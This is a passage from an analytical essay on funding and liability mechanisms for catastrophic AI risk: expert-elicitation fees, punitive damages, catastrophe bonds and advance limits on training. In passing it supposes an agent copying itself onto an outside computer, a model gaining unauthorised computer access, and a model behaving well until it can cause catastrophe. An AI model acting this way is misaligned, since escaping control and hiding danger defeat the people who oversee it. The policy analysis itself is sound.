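The method's biggest weakness is that it can reward honest experts who are all wrong, because it compares their answers with other answers rather than with what eventually happens. If the government had used it on reactor experts in the early 1970s, it might well have paid them for sincerely underestimating the danger. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. His better defence is that a rough fee is likely to do more good than no fee.

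The fee would also have to depend on how a developer behaves. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely. But in his sample survey question, experts estimate the likelihood of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on their estimate, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same. The experts would need to judge particular companies and their safeguards, which would probably require the inspections he hopes to avoid.

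He would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, including $12 million from the government, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This would encourage developers to pay for research together.

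### Making smaller cases expensive

Weil wants courts to charge AI developers for the same uninsurable risks. He observes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond compensation, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

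The simplest version of the calculation divides the expected uninsurable harm by the chance of a smaller, related accident to get the amount a court should add to the damages for that accident. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster does $1 billion of expected harm a year. If the smaller accident does $50 million of damage and has a 1 in 10 chance each year, the court would have to add $10 billion to the $50 million. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion a year for the larger danger. But if the smaller accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the court would have to add $1 trillion, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying it. The proposal therefore works best when smaller accidents are much more common than disasters.

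Nobody outside the company has to monitor it until something goes wrong. Then the victims' lawyers investigate, often for a share of the award, so they lose their time and expenses if they fail. Judges and jurors lose nothing if they misjudge the risk. The developer has the strongest reason to look for problems beforehand. According to Harvard College's announcement of a talk he gave (2026), Weil also supports insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. If those policies covered punitive damages, an insurer could have billions of dollars at stake in the smaller cases and much more reason to inspect.

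A developer could train a model to avoid the minor accidents that lead to lawsuits, removing the warnings while leaving the cause of a catastrophe untouched. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this problem and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely the minor harm is connected to the catastrophic one. A chatbot that defamed somebody would not lead to a very large award, but an agent that copied itself onto an outside computer might, because measures to stop it could also stop a worse escape.

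Courts would then have to measure that connection. Trout doubts that they could do so consistently, and he thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He also warns that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the $10 billion award above is 200 times the compensation. Legislation could give courts a formula, with evidence from safety researchers, but it might not overcome the constitutional objection.

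In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing AI, replying to critics who think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. But he concedes in his post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that give no warning.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds let insurers pass rare losses to investors. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive a yearly payment for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

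AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier developers. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for accepting an unfamiliar risk:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers paid $10 million a year each, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. According to the article, the market could later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion, depending partly on whether governments made the bonds compulsory. The 2% figure is an assumption that can't be checked against experience, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

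Independent assessors would rate each developer's safety, and a worse rating would increase its payments. The investors could lose their whole investment, so they would have a reason to study the ratings. Like the Manchester boiler inspectors, the assessors would lose only their reputations if they missed something. A bad rating that doubled a developer's payments from $10 million to $20 million would hardly affect a company with revenue of $50 billion.

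Deciding when the fund should pay may be the hardest part. A court judgment would show that the developer was responsible, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to computers without permission, would allow faster payment but might have little to do with the damage. Leung and colleagues think that the lack of an accepted trigger explains why no such bonds exist. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when the technical failure occurs and paying once a court has confirmed liability. That would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait.

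An AI disaster would probably also make technology shares crash, so investors would lose money on their AI bonds and their shares at once. Hurricane bonds mostly don't have this problem. AI Frontiers replies that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. Some hedge funds would probably do that, but it would cost money and make the bonds less attractive.

The article adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might instead refuse because they didn't understand the trigger. An advantage of the bonds is that the money would already be in the fund when a disaster happened. But a $500 million fund would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so its investors would have no more reason than an insurer to care about the difference.

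### Why extinction needs limits set in advance

Reinsurance, bonds and lawsuits all depend on somebody being alive to pay or collect. Trout notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. A fee collected before training avoids part of this problem, because the developer pays while everyone is still alive. The fee could make a developer more careful, though it couldn't compensate anyone.

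Such a fee would depend almost entirely on the estimated probability of extinction, which nobody can check. Suppose the fee valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, for a total of $8 quadrillion. If experts put the chance of extinction from a training run at 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay. At 1 in a million, it would be $8 billion, which the largest developers could treat as a normal business expense. Whether the fee prevented the training run would therefore depend on which experts the government believed.

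An insurer that sets a premium too low can raise it later, as the FDIC did after banks failed. Nobody could raise a fee for extinction risk after an extinction, and a payment would not give the people at risk any say over the danger.

Governments therefore need to forbid some conduct beforehand, whatever a developer offers to pay. For example, they could require developers to run any model that can break into computer networks only on isolated computers until independent examiners have tested its safeguards. An inspector can check that condition without knowing the odds of extinction, but would also need the power to stop the work.

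Regulators can also misjudge the danger or grow careless, and an unnecessary limit could delay useful technology. These are good reasons to test the regulators and review the limits regularly, but not to rely on compensation that nobody could collect.

Insurers' work on smaller accidents could still reduce the risk of extinction where the two have the same causes. If half of that risk came from the same security failures that let agents break into other companies' systems, and insurers' safeguards prevented half of those failures, the total risk would fall by a quarter. Safeguards against unrelated accidents, such as a chatbot giving wrong dishwasher instructions, would barely reduce it. AI Frontiers claims that linking bond payments to safety ratings would reduce the risk of extinction as well as the risk of the disasters the bonds cover. That is plausible for security failures, but nobody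 knows how much of the extinction risk comes from them.

The benefit would be smaller if insurance encouraged developers to take more risks, or if preventing minor accidents hid a problem that was getting worse. Insurers could reduce the second danger by requiring developers to report near misses.

The hardest case is an AI model that behaves well until it is able to cause a catastrophe. There would be no smaller claims beforehand to investigate, so inspectors would have to look for the danger directly. An insurer that thought such a disaster very unlikely would have little reason to pay for these inspections, and no reason if the disaster would leave nobody to make a claim.
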